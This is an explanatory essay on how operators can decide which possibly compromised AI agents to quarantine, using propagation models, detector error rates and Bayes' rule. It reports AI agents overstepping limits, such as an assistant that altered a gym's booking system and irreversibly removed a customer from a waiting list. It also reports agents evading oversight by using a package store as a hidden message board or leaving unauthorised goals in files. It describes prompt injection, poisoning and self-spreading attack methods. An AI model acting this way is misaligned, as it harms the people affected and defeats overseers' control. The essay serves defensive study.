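# Which AI Agents to Quarantine When Compromise Is Uncertain

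## The decision an operator faces

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to work towards a goal over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and plans again. Software without that loop, such as a chatbot that answers one question and stops, is not an agent. An agent in a customer service department might read a complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and write back to the customer without an employee approving each step.

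*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common format for reporting each agent's state, defines the operator as the person responsible for a deployment of agents, or software acting on that person's behalf. Sometimes one of the operator's agents will look wrong. An attacker may have taken control of it, or it may be handling an unusual but legitimate job. Because agents pass work to one another, a compromised agent can corrupt others while the operator investigates, but shutting down a sound one halts whatever depends on it. Quarantining an agent means restricting it before anyone has confirmed that it is compromised, and the operator usually has to decide whether to do so with poor evidence.

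### How agents are linked

Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent can affect what another does or knows. The simplest kind is a message. An agent can also delegate part of a task to another agent, often with permission to use some tool or account. Agents may share a memory, where one writes notes that others later read. They may also download software from a shared package store, an internal server that holds programs. Such a store becomes a link once agents can write to it. In 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used one as a message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

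According to *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, messages spread influence, shared state preserves it, and delegation transfers authority. A false note in shared memory can therefore mislead an agent that starts work after the note's author has gone.

In an interaction graph, each agent is a node, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first one's output can reach the second, directly or through a shared store. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), which tests a detector for misbehaving agents, uses a graph of this kind and lets the arrows change from one time step to the next, because some agents change partners during a job. A compromise can spread in the direction of the arrows, so an agent that reads from ten others and writes to none cannot pass one on, though it can still do damage with its own tools.

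The map grows quickly as agents are added. Gosmar and colleagues count 15 possible pairs among 6 agents, 190 among 20 and 1,225 among 50, and each pair allows two arrows, one in each direction. Real fleets have far fewer links. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that organisations seldom connect their agents on purpose, apart from coding tools that start several worker agents for one job. But they found that agents working for different employees may be connected through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Nobody designed those links, so an operator who draws the map from design documents will leave them out.

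### How an agent becomes compromised

An agent is compromised when it follows instructions or strategies its operator has not authorised, whether they came from an attacker, another agent or the agent itself.

The best-known cause of compromise is prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in a web page or an email as an instruction. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-reading agent to download malware.

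An attacker can also poison something the agent relies on, such as its memory, a tool or a software package. The software security organisation OWASP (2025) cites a memory attack on Google's Gemini, and poisoned memories that changed behaviour long after the original exchange. If a tool or package is poisoned, the agent may install it itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists several cases from outside the laboratory. In one, a destructive instruction entered an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension through a compromised build credential. In another, malware in the Nx software package ran the coding agents already on a machine and used them to search for sensitive files.

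Some compromises involve no attacker, because an agent can reach its goal by a shortcut that nobody approved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays an August news report about an assistant whose user had asked only for a gym booking. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo that. The operator is in much the same position as with a hijacked agent. In both cases, an agent with real permissions is using them in ways the operator never allowed, and other agents may be acting on its output.

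An agent that makes a mistake is not necessarily compromised. *PropGuard* (2026), a method for tracing and repairing bad influence among agents, gives its diagnosing model a list of criteria for compromise. An agent counts as compromised if it has adopted the position of a manipulated neighbour or blindly follows corrupted output from a tool. It does not count if it shows genuine uncertainty, or discusses several views without pushing a particular wrong answer. The criterion covering agents that try to sway others by asserting answers without evidence is harder to apply. Reid and colleagues name fabricated answers and misstated confidence among the ordinary failings of language models, so a healthy but overconfident agent could easily meet that criterion.

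### Scores and the two errors

An agent's reports about itself are weak evidence of whether it is compromised. Gosmar and colleagues point out that a compromised agent can keep sending well-formed reports of good health indefinitely. Operators instead rely on detectors, which are programs that watch messages, behaviour or the model's internal activity. A detector gives an agent a suspicion score, a number that expresses how compromised the agent looks.

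In an example from Gosmar and colleagues, a monitoring agent raises an alert, with a confidence of 0.92, that an agent which writes summaries is suspected of having taken in injected instructions. The alert puts the summary writer under review. A separate coordinator then compares the alert with others, may question the agent directly, and chooses between quarantine, reduced permissions and release. Separating detection from decision seems right, since a score of 0.92 does not mean that 92 of every 100 agents with that score are compromised. But their format also defines "under review" as a suspension, so the summary writer stops working before the coordinator has decided anything, and even a review causes some of the disruption of a quarantine.

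An operator can restrict a healthy agent, which is a false quarantine, or leave a compromised one at work, which is a missed compromise. Making the detector more sensitive reduces missed compromises but increases false quarantines, and a poor detector produces many of both errors. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) tested a filter that checks what each agent in a group visibly commits to and rejects whatever looks corrupted. Over 65 problems, the filter rejected 33 of 65 corrupted contributions and 89 of 188 honest ones. The group's share of exactly correct answers fell from 23.1% without the filter to 20.0% with it.

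The corrupted contributions were hard for that filter to catch because they looked plausible. The same paper tested a different check, based on the size of the internal signals that agents pass to one another, against cruder attacks that filled those signals with random noise or inflated them. The check rejected all 7,405 malicious agents under each attack, and the paper reported no honest agents among those rejected. How far an operator can trust a score depends a good deal on the kind of compromise behind it, which the operator also does not know in advance.

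### Four choices

The operator can leave the agent running and watch it. This keeps the agent's work and lets the operator collect more evidence, but a compromised agent will go on doing harm and reaching its neighbours. Watching is reasonable when the score is low or the agent can do little damage. However, agents act at machine speed, and Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system faster than a person can intervene.

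A rate limit caps how many messages the agent may send or actions it may take in a given time. It mainly limits spread, since fewer messages give the agent fewer chances to mislead others. It does much less to prevent direct harm, the damage the agent does with its own tools and permissions, because almost any cap would still allow one fraudulent payment or one database deletion.

Isolation cuts off all of the agent's messages, tools and credentials (the passwords and keys that let it into other systems). This stops the direct harm and the spread, but also the agent's legitimate work. Operators should check that a system's quarantine button cuts off all three. In the sequence that Gosmar and colleagues describe, a quarantined agent loses its turn to speak in group conversations and receives no new tasks, and the operator may also revoke the credential it uses to report its status. These steps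 don't remove its other credentials or its access to tools.

Even complete isolation affects only the agent itself. Yang and colleagues write that "containment is not recovery," because the effects of a compromised agent's actions can survive in memories, files, credentials, delegated permissions and any further agents it has started. Isolation also doesn't remove bad instructions that recipients have already taken in.

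The remaining choice is to reset the agent to a known clean state by clearing its memory, its credentials and its context (the text the model is currently working from). The main advantage is that the agent can then go back to work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that operators can roll a system back to known good behaviour. A reset fails when the cause lies outside the agent. If the poisoned package is still in the store, or the false note is still in the shared memory, the clean agent may read it again.

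An operator can combine these options, for instance by isolating an agent and resetting it before letting it return. Their drawbacks are easier to see when each option is considered separately.

### Three agents and two rankings

Suppose a detector has flagged three agents in an operator's fleet. Worker A passes its results to one other agent, coordinator B hands out tasks to 20, and research agent C circulates its findings to 8. The operator must choose an action for each one now and will look at the fleet again at the next review. The numbers below are invented, and losses are in arbitrary units that could stand for money or hours.

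| Agent | Agents it sends to | Cost of isolation if healthy | Cost of a rate limit if healthy | Cost of a reset if healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Coordinator B | 20 | 40 | 3 | 15 |
| Research agent C | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Some values are the same for all three. A compromised agent does 10 units of direct harm before the next review. Its transmission probability, the chance that it compromises any given recipient in that time, is 0.3. Isolation stops all of the direct harm and spread. A rate limit stops 80% of the spread but none of the direct harm. A reset works 90% of the time.

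The harm from restricting an agent depends on what the agent does. Isolating a healthy B leaves 20 agents without instructions and does 40 units of harm, as much as four compromised agents do directly. Isolating A does 2 units of harm, while slowing it down does 3. Isolation can do less harm than slowing when a spare worker immediately takes over an isolated agent's job, whereas a slowed worker keeps its job and delays everyone.

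An operator with limited time who deals with the most suspicious agent first may leave until last the agent that could spread a compromise the most. Suppose the detector scores A highest, then C, then B, and the operator deals with them in that order. We leave aside for now what probabilities those scores stand for. A has only one recipient, so if it is compromised, it will compromise 0.3 other agents on average before the next review, compared with 2.4 for C and 6 for B.

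Ranking by number of links fixes this but reverses the order to B, C, A. The operator then starts with B, the agent with the lowest suspicion score. If B is healthy, as its low score suggests it may well be, isolating it loses 40 units and prevents no harm. The operator isolates A last, although A is the most likely of the three to be compromised and isolating it would lose almost nothing.

Neither order uses the cost columns, and an operator who knows which agent to deal with first must still decide what to do with it. An operator worried about B could isolate it and risk losing 40 units. A rate limit would risk only 3 units and cut the expected number of newly compromised recipients from 6 to 1.2, but a compromised B would still do its 10 units of direct harm.

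## How compromise passes from one agent to another

The transmission probability of 0.3 in the example covers several events, all of which must happen for a compromise to pass from one agent to another. Suppose research agent C has taken in a false instruction to skip the approval step for refunds. C has to write something that contains the instruction, such as a summary of its findings. The summary has to reach another agent, which has to read it and follow the instruction. For the compromise to spread further, that agent must also repeat the instruction in something it writes.

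Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguish exposure, in which an agent receives the bad content, from adoption, in which it acts on the content or repeats it. Closing a channel prevents exposure, while better training or a warning makes adoption less likely. After an incident, an operator may be able to tell from access logs which agents opened C's summary, but some of those agents will have ignored the instruction, so isolating all of them will quarantine healthy agents.

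An agent can also pass on an instruction without acting on it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, in *AgentWorm*. With the model Kimi-K2.5, the harmful command ran in 48% of trials, but the agent passed on the attack in 55%. A detector that looks only for harmful actions would miss compromised agents that don't take any.

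### The states of a session

Wu and colleagues adapt a standard model from epidemiology. They track sessions, where a session is one agent working on one job, because the compromise sits in the text the model is working from and not in the model itself. Two sessions of the same model can therefore be in different states:

- A susceptible session has a clean context.
- An exposed session has received bad content but has not yet acted on it or repeated it.
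- An infected session is compromised and can pass the compromise on.
- A recovered session has corrected itself, or the operator has isolated or reset it.

Recovery gives no lasting immunity, so a session that has recovered can become susceptible again and catch the same compromise a second time.

A session can also become compromised without any contact, as when an agent finds a forbidden shortcut by itself. If this happens with probability p at each decision, the chance of at least one case in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. At one in 10,000 per decision, a fleet that makes 10,000 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one case. Operators of a large fleet should expect such cases even if each agent almost never goes wrong, and the damage depends a good deal on how far each case spreads. The formula is only a baseline because agents that share a model and a prompt may well fail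 together.

### The reproduction number

In a fleet of similar agents, the reproduction number is the number of handoffs a compromised session makes before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that the receiving agent adopts the compromise at each handoff. Five handoffs with a 0.3 chance each give a reproduction number of 1.5. Each round of compromises is then 1.5 times as large as the last, so the tenth round after a single case would contain about 58 sessions if the fleet were big enough.

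To stop this growth, the operator has to bring the number below 1. If the transmission probability stays at 0.3, this requires fewer than 3.33 contacts per session. Cutting contacts from five to three lowers the number to 0.9. The operator could instead keep all five contacts and reduce the transmission probability below 0.2. Faster containment also works, because a session that stays compromised for half as long makes about half as many handoffs.

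An outbreak dies out if each compromised session compromises fewer than one other on average. If that average is 0.8, the first session compromises an average of 0.8 others, those compromise 0.64, and so on. The average outbreak, counting the first session, is therefore 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 compromised sessions. It is two sessions at 0.5 and ten at 0.9. An operator who gets the number just below 1 has prevented runaway growth but can still expect sizeable outbreaks.

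The reproduction number is an average, and single outbreaks vary a lot. If the first compromised session has five contacts and a 0.3 chance of compromising each, the reproduction number is 1.5, but there is a 17% chance that the session compromises none of them.

Published reproduction numbers for agents depend heavily on the assumed number of contacts. Zhang and colleagues estimate values from 2.0 to 4.2 for different models. They measured how often the attack succeeded against one agent (40% to 84%) and multiplied by an assumed five contacts. With two contacts, the same success rates would give 0.8 to 1.7, so the most resistant model would fall below the threshold of 1.

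### Fleets with different kinds of agent

A single number of contacts describes a mixed fleet badly. Suppose each worker takes instructions from one coordinator and sends its results to another, and each coordinator instructs 20 workers. With a transmission probability of 0.3 throughout, the expected numbers of new compromises are:

| Newly compromised | By one compromised worker | By one compromised coordinator |
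|---|---|---|
| Workers | 0 | 6 |
| Coordinators | 0.3 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues call such a table the next-generation matrix, K. Each entry is the rate at which one kind of agent hands work to another, multiplied by the chance of adoption and divided by the rate at which compromised agents recover. The reproduction number is the largest eigenvalue of K. It is the factor by which compromises multiply each round once the mix of agents has settled. Here it is the square root of 6 × 0.3, or about 1.34.

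Over two rounds, one compromised worker leads on average to 0.3 compromised coordinators and then to 1.8 compromised workers, so compromise can spread even though the worker's own figure is only 0.3. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives another example with two classes of agent. Neither class could sustain an outbreak alone, but feedback between them raises the reproduction number to 1.092. External isolation and limits on what persists between sessions reduce it to 0.381.

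If the operator makes coordinators harder to mislead, so that a worker compromises its coordinator with probability 0.1, the reproduction number falls to 0.77. The expected size of an outbreak comes from the matrix (I − K)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, which adds up the first case, the cases it causes, the cases those cause, and so on. The column for each kind of agent sums to the average size of an outbreak that starts with that kind. An outbreak that starts with a worker then reaches 2.75 sessions on average, and one that starts with a coordinator reaches 17.5. A suspected coordinator is therefore much more urgent than a suspected worker, even though the fleet is below the threshold.

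The calculation assumes a large fleet in which compromised agents keep contacting healthy ones. If the workers instead reported to the coordinator that instructed them, many of their messages would go to an agent that was already compromised, and the matrix would overstate the spread. Wu and colleagues warn that repeated contacts and limited capacity can shift the threshold.

### Adoption after a handoff

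To measure adoption, Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated jobs such as issuing refunds, releasing software and handling medical data. In each job the agent has two tools for looking things up, one that commits a violation and one that completes the work safely. A version of Qwen-27B with weakened refusals wrote an opening history for each job, in which an agent looks into the task and then calls the harmful tool. The researchers cut each history off before the call took effect, gave it to the model under test as its own earlier work, and told the model to continue. A protected log recorded whether the model then committed the violation.

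Each model also did a legitimate version of every job and received a direct request to commit the violation. The main results cover four models:

| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after an inherited history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that almost never causes harm by itself may still finish a harmful job that seems to be under way, so refusing direct requests is only partial protection. GLM-5.3 refused or failed to carry out 80% of direct requests, but it caused harm in more than half of the jobs it inherited.

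The unfinished tool call seems to matter most. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused no harm when the researchers kept only a quarter, half or three quarters of the history, but its harm rate was 85% with the full history. It never completed the job safely with a shortened history, because it stalled or ran out of time. GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 shortened runs that ended with a complete tool call and in none of the other 38. Wu and colleagues recommend that a recipient check any consequential action against its current permissions, whatever the previous agent had planned.

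Using the 40–95% as a transmission probability would be a mistake. The recipient saw the history as its own work, and a message from another agent might influence it less. The histories came from one deliberately weakened model, and each model attempted each job only once per condition. The test also ended with the recipient, so it could not show an outbreak spreading by itself.

### Experiments with several agents

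Well before 2026, researchers had shown that compromise can spread through groups of agents. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) placed self-copying instructions in documents that one agent would read, and that agent passed the instructions along a line of others. In a simulated town of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, the instructions reached every agent in about 5 turns when the town had 10 agents and about 6 turns when it had 20. They spread quickly at first, then more slowly as fewer healthy agents remained. The instructions survived only when the agents' memory systems ranked them as important, and otherwise died out after about three turns.

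Lee and Tiwari also found that labelling messages as coming from another agent reduced successful attacks by only 5%, but combining the label with a second way of marking text stopped every attack. The models they tested are now old, but the experiments showed that a compromise could spread beyond the agent that first read the bad document.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that spread because agents persuade one another to adopt them. In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One started out compromised and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as compromised only if, at the end, its memory file clearly argued for the idea.

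A call for AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Benign causes such as whale welfare spread more easily. Adoption also depended on how the agents were connected. It was low when the first agent could reach only one other, because the idea usually didn't spread from that agent to a third.

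Their second setting was a chain of agents that met in pairs and afterwards kept their files but not their conversations. Some agents had saved the message in a file that is loaded into their basic instructions at every start. These agents compromised the next one in 55% of meetings. Agents that had saved it in other files did so in 17%, mostly because they never brought it up again. Papadopoulos and colleagues show that if each meeting succeeds with probability p, spread tends to grow once an agent meets more than 1/p others. An agent with the message in its startup file would need at least two meetings, and the rest would need at least six. Stopping agents from editing their own startup instructions should therefore slow this kind of spread considerably, even if the agents fall back on other files.

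Adding a one-paragraph warning to the agents' instructions helped even more. The warning described self-spreading ideas and included an instruction not to pass them on. It completely stopped the spread of messages containing a request to perform a particular action. The researchers then searched for messages that would get past the warning, but none of the more than 150 candidates they tried over 15 rounds spread beyond one hop. That search used only Claude Haiku 4.5, so a better attack may exist, but the warning takes almost no effort to add and operators should probably include it. It may be less effective against an inherited job of the RogueHandoff kind, which contains no request to spread anything.

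There is less evidence of such spread outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, up to March 2026. They found about 2,000 posts designed to spread themselves, but no clear case of sustained spread from agent to agent. In the most prominent attempt, seven accounts posting in sync wrote most of the messages, and activity soon fell when they stopped. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited. Their chain experiment probably made spread easier than it would be in ordinary work, since the agents had little else to do and could rewrite their own instructions. But the researchers developed the messages against only two models, and messages tailored to other models might spread more easily.

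Tests of single agents can mislead about how agents will behave in a network. Microsoft found Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace. But in a network of agents, Microsoft saw single malicious messages spread, and even models like GPT-5 struggled. The two results are only loosely comparable because the models and settings differed.

Contacts also differ in their effect. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, as it does when people wait for several acquaintances to agree before changing their minds. Adoption also depends on how plausible the claim is, how reliable its source seems and what the agent already believes. If two contacts each had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one would succeed 51% of the time. On an S-shaped curve, one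 contact may have almost no effect, while several together have far more than independent chances would predict. A reproduction number measured from single contacts could therefore look safe but prove too low once a cluster of agents agrees. In the same experiments, removing an established belief was harder than preventing it, which favours acting early.

### Links missing from the map

Wu and colleagues also looked for paths between AI test runs that were supposed to be separate. They examined 14 deployments across 15 public code repositories and ran five tests of their own. One test used mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that runs each job in its own container, a walled-off environment on a shared machine. By default, two containers joined the same network. The researchers put three freshly generated strings in one container and read all three from the other. Turning off the receiving container's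 network closed the path. The same kind of attempt failed in Harbor, another system, which gives each project its own network.

The audit also found other kinds of paths. Some browser-testing systems give separate runs the same application and account, so one run may be able to leave text where another will read it. These findings don't show that an agent would find such a path unaided, because the researchers supplied the address and used no AI model in the test. But OpenAI's agents did find one when they used the package store as a message board.

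Compromise sometimes passes between agents through their users. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants with private memories and no way to contact one another. Their users exchanged reports and other files, and asked the assistants to read and write them. In the larger simulations, an attack that began in one file reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, with chains of up to eight hops. The main version of the attack needed the assistants to send files to an outside server, so strict limits on outgoing traffic would block that version.

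The amount of file sharing could determine whether such an attack keeps spreading. In the study's quietest simulated workplaces and households, an assistant received an average of 1.2 files from other assistants, compared with 4.6 in the busiest. If each file had a 0.3 chance of passing on a compromise, the reproduction number would be roughly 0.4 in the quiet settings and 1.4 in the busy ones, so an attack on the same assistants would tend to die out in the quiet settings but could keep spreading in the busy ones.

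Compromise can also pass to sessions that have not started yet. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, gave an agent an unauthorised goal that it could not act on, then started a clean agent that could. The only connection between them was what the first agent had left behind. The clean agent carried out the goal in 71% of runs. Having a second model check what went into memory reduced this to 34%. Removing the memory tool reduced it to 11%, but not to zero, because agents wrote the goal into ordinary files instead. An operator who closes one channel should therefore not assume that everything it carried will stop. The researchers had spelled out the goal for the first agent, so the 71% is weak evidence of how often agents would do this unprompted.

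### What an operator has to measure

The experiments cannot give a reproduction number for any particular fleet because Wu and colleagues did not measure how often agents make contact or how long they stay compromised. They say the number has to be estimated for each deployment. An operator needs to know how often compromises start, how many agents of each kind a compromised agent reaches, how often those agents adopt the compromise, and how long it lasts.

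Logs of which agents read which messages and files give an initial count of contacts. To look for unknown links, an operator can have one agent's environment write a random string and check whether any other agent's environment can read it, as Wu and colleagues did. They advise repeating the check across successive runs, because files and accounts can connect sessions that run at different times. Past incidents and drills can show how long containment takes.

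To estimate the adoption rate, the operator can send harmless test instructions to copies of the fleet's own agents. If none of 20 independent tests succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a compromised coordinator with 20 recipients would compromise 2.8 of them on average. The operator would need 59 tests without a success to be confident that the rate is below 5%, at which the same coordinator would compromise one recipient on average.

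Even careful tests will miss some links. Suppose an operator cuts each agent's contacts from five to three and calculates a reproduction number of 0.9. If each agent also reaches one more agent through a shared folder that nobody noticed, the true number is 1.2 and outbreaks can still grow. It therefore makes sense to aim well below 1. With two known contacts per agent, the calculated number would be 0.6 and the true number, including the folder, would be 0.9. Missed links would also affect any estimate of the percolation threshold, the share of agents whose removal breaks up the network.

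## From suspicion score to probability of compromise

The detector scored worker A highest, then research agent C, then coordinator B. The operator can't infer from this ranking alone how likely each agent is to be compromised, because that also depends on how often the detector is wrong and how common compromise is in the fleet. With the error rates assumed below, the probability of compromise is 60% for A, 25% for C and 10% for B.

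### What detectors read

Many detectors analyze agents' messages. The one in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) checks each sentence for factual errors and adds up its confidence in the errors it finds. It flags an agent as suspicious if the total passes a threshold. It is meant to catch agents whose messages are mostly true but contain a few damaging falsehoods.

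Other detectors check tool calls, which are an agent's requests to run a command, change a file or use another program. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has one that can block an action before it happens. Detectors that check messages or tool calls need an accurate record of what the agent did, but an agent may falsify its transcript. A detector can instead read the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, but an operator who rents a model from another company usually can't see those.

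Some detectors look for patterns across the interaction graph. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents agents and tools as nodes, and the messages and tool calls between them as links. Its detector can flag an agent that uses a tool outside its permissions, a message that changes a task without authority, or a chain of steps that looks dangerous only as a whole. The paper presents case studies on an email assistant and Microsoft's Magentic-One agents. Case studies can show that a detector catches particular attacks, but an operator also needs to know how often it flags healthy agents.

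None of these detectors necessarily produces a probability. The sum of sentence errors can exceed 1, and an agent that writes long reports gives the checker more chances to find a mistake. *PropGuard* gives each agent a number between 0 and 1 but uses it only to choose where to start a closer inspection.

### Bayes' rule for the three agents

The detection rate is the share of compromised agents that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of healthy agents that it flags. Suppose the operator's detector has a detection rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 6%, and the base rate of compromise is 2%. In a fleet of 5,000 agents, 100 are then compromised and 4,900 are healthy. The detector flags 98 of the compromised agents and 294 of the healthy ones, so 98 of the 392 flagged agents are compromised. If the operator knows only that C was flagged, C's probability of compromise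 is therefore 25%. Three quarters of the flagged agents are healthy, even though the detector classifies 98% of compromised agents and 94% of healthy agents correctly.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. A base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 98/6 or about 16.3, and it measures how much more often a flag appears on a compromised agent than on a healthy one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

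odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

For C, 1/49 × 98/6 = 1/3. Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%.

Coordinators do more varied work than other agents, so suppose the operator watches them with a looser version of the detector, which also catches 98% of compromised agents but flags 18% of healthy ones. B's odds of being compromised are then 1/49 × 98/18 = 1/9, which is a probability of 10%.

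A flag from the stricter detector would put A at 25% as well, but the operator can also see in the logs that A has just used a credential for the first time. Suppose 45% of compromised agents and 10% of healthy ones do this between reviews, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If this signal is independent of the flag, A's odds of being compromised rise from 1/3 to 1.5, a probability of 60%.

| Agent | Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of compromise |
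|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Flag and new credential | 73.5 | 60% |
| Coordinator B | Flag from the looser detector | 5.4 | 10% |
| Research agent C | Flag | 16.3 | 25% |

When compromise is rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few compromised agents. A perfect detection rate would raise C's probability of compromise only from 25.0% to 25.4%, while halving the false alarm rate to 3% would raise it to 40%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about attacks on ordinary computers and concludes that the false alarm rate limits how well a detector can perform. In an example from a lecture in UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, 1% of traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90% of the time, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

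C's 25% also depends on the 2% base rate, which an operator can only estimate. Suppose a thorough inspection of 200 randomly chosen agents finds four compromised. The 95% confidence interval for the base rate would be about 0.5% to 5%, which would put C's probability between about 8% and 46%.

The sample has to be random. An operator who mostly inspects agents that look suspicious will overestimate the fleet's rate of compromise. Braunstein, Budzynski and Mariani (2023), in *Statistical Mechanics of Inference in Epidemic Spreading*, simulated the same problem in an epidemic where people with symptoms were more likely to get tested. Ignoring this bias led to a substantial overestimate of how many people were infected. They corrected the overestimate by including the chance of getting tested in the model.

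### Signals that overlap

The jump from 25% to 60% for A suggests that it is better to wait for more evidence than to act on a single alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies of this kind for company networks, because so few users are hackers that acting on every alarm is expensive. Waiting risks less harm with A, which has one recipient, than with B, which could mislead 20 agents in the meantime.

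But further evidence should change the probability less when it has the same source as the first. Suppose A's second signal came from another program that reads the same messages as the detector. Both would tend to flag healthy agents that write in an unusual way. The second program might flag only 10% of all healthy agents but 30% of the healthy agents that the detector has already flagged. If it still flags 45% of the compromised agents that the detector has flagged, the relevant likelihood ratio is 45/30 = 1.5, and A's probability of compromise is 33%.

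In the extreme case, the second detector is effectively a copy of the first, so its flag adds no information and A stays at 25%. An operator who treated the two as independent would multiply the odds by 16.3 twice and get 84%. This could easily happen if an operator buys two detectors built on the same language model. To check, the operator should measure the second detector's error rates among agents that the first has flagged.

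### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often agents with that score turn out to be compromised. For example, a quarter of agents scored at 0.25 should be compromised. An operator can test this by grouping past cases by score and comparing each group's score with the fraction that investigators eventually found to be compromised.

A detector can be well calibrated on its test set but badly miscalibrated in a real fleet, because the base rates of compromise differ. Gosmar and colleagues' monitoring agent reported a confidence of 0.92 that a summary writer was compromised. Suppose that number came from a detector calibrated on a test set in which half the agents were compromised. The prior odds were even, so the likelihood ratio is 0.92/0.08 = 11.5. In a fleet with a base rate of 2%, the same score corresponds to only a 19% probability of compromise.

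Calibration also needs reliable records of which agents were compromised, and routine approvals by employees may not provide them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Most of those requests may well be harmless, but Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warned that people who see many of them stop paying close attention.

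### Error rates in practice

Claude Code's checker works in two stages. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's tests, reports its error rates. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, but raised the share of missed attacks from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. If 2% of calls were attempts at theft, a call flagged by the first stage alone would have a 19% chance of being one, and a call flagged by the full system would have an 83% chance. The extra misses therefore seem acceptable given how much more reliable the flags become.

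These rates are for single tool calls, but a quarantine decision is about an agent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a healthy agent that makes 100 calls has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. An operator who isolates an agent after any flagged call would often isolate healthy agents that make many calls. It would be better to measure how often the checker flags healthy and compromised agents over a review period.

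Error rates also depend on the cases tested. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than it should. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a stress test with 128 scenarios, which varied how much an action would affect and how risky the environment was. The checker blocked 27 of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (a 19% detection rate) and 22 of the 111 that didn't (a 20% false alarm rate). In that test, a block was therefore no evidence that an action was unauthorised.

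The two detectors in *When Latent Agents Lie*, a text filter and a magnitude check, differ even more. In the paper's system, several specialist agents each hold part of the evidence for a question and report to a coordinator. Each sends a short written statement and its KV cache, the model's internal record of the text it has processed. The coordinator's model can use the cache directly, but a person or program that checks only the text cannot inspect it.

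The text filter read only the written statements. Its detection rate was 51% and its false alarm rate 47%, so the likelihood ratio was only 1.07. About 26% of all contributions were malicious, compared with 27% of those the filter rejected, so a rejection was almost no evidence that a contribution was malicious. The filter also made the coordinator's answers worse, probably because it threw out facts that only one specialist had.

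The magnitude check compared the size of the numbers in each specialist's cache with the median for the other specialists, and rejected any specialist whose figure was more than 1.25 times that median. It had a perfect record against the two crude attacks, random noise and an eightfold inflation, because both made the numbers unusually large.

A subtler attack can change what a cache means without changing its size. The researchers tried three attacks that kept the size normal, and the check caught none of the 65 malicious specialists in any of them. Two of the three did no noticeable damage. The third, which required full access to the coordinator's model, cut accuracy from 32.3% to 7.7%. The best of the other simple statistics they tried caught 35% of malicious specialists at a false alarm rate of 5%. At a base rate of 2%, a specialist it flagged would have a 13% chance of being compromised.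 Attackers who know what a detector measures can adapt to it, either to hide a compromised agent or to get a healthy one flagged.

An operator should therefore keep separate error rates for different kinds of compromise. Suppose half of a fleet's compromises are crude, and a check catches all of those and none of the others. A clean result would then lower an agent's probability of compromise from 2% to only about 1%.

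### Evidence from neighbours

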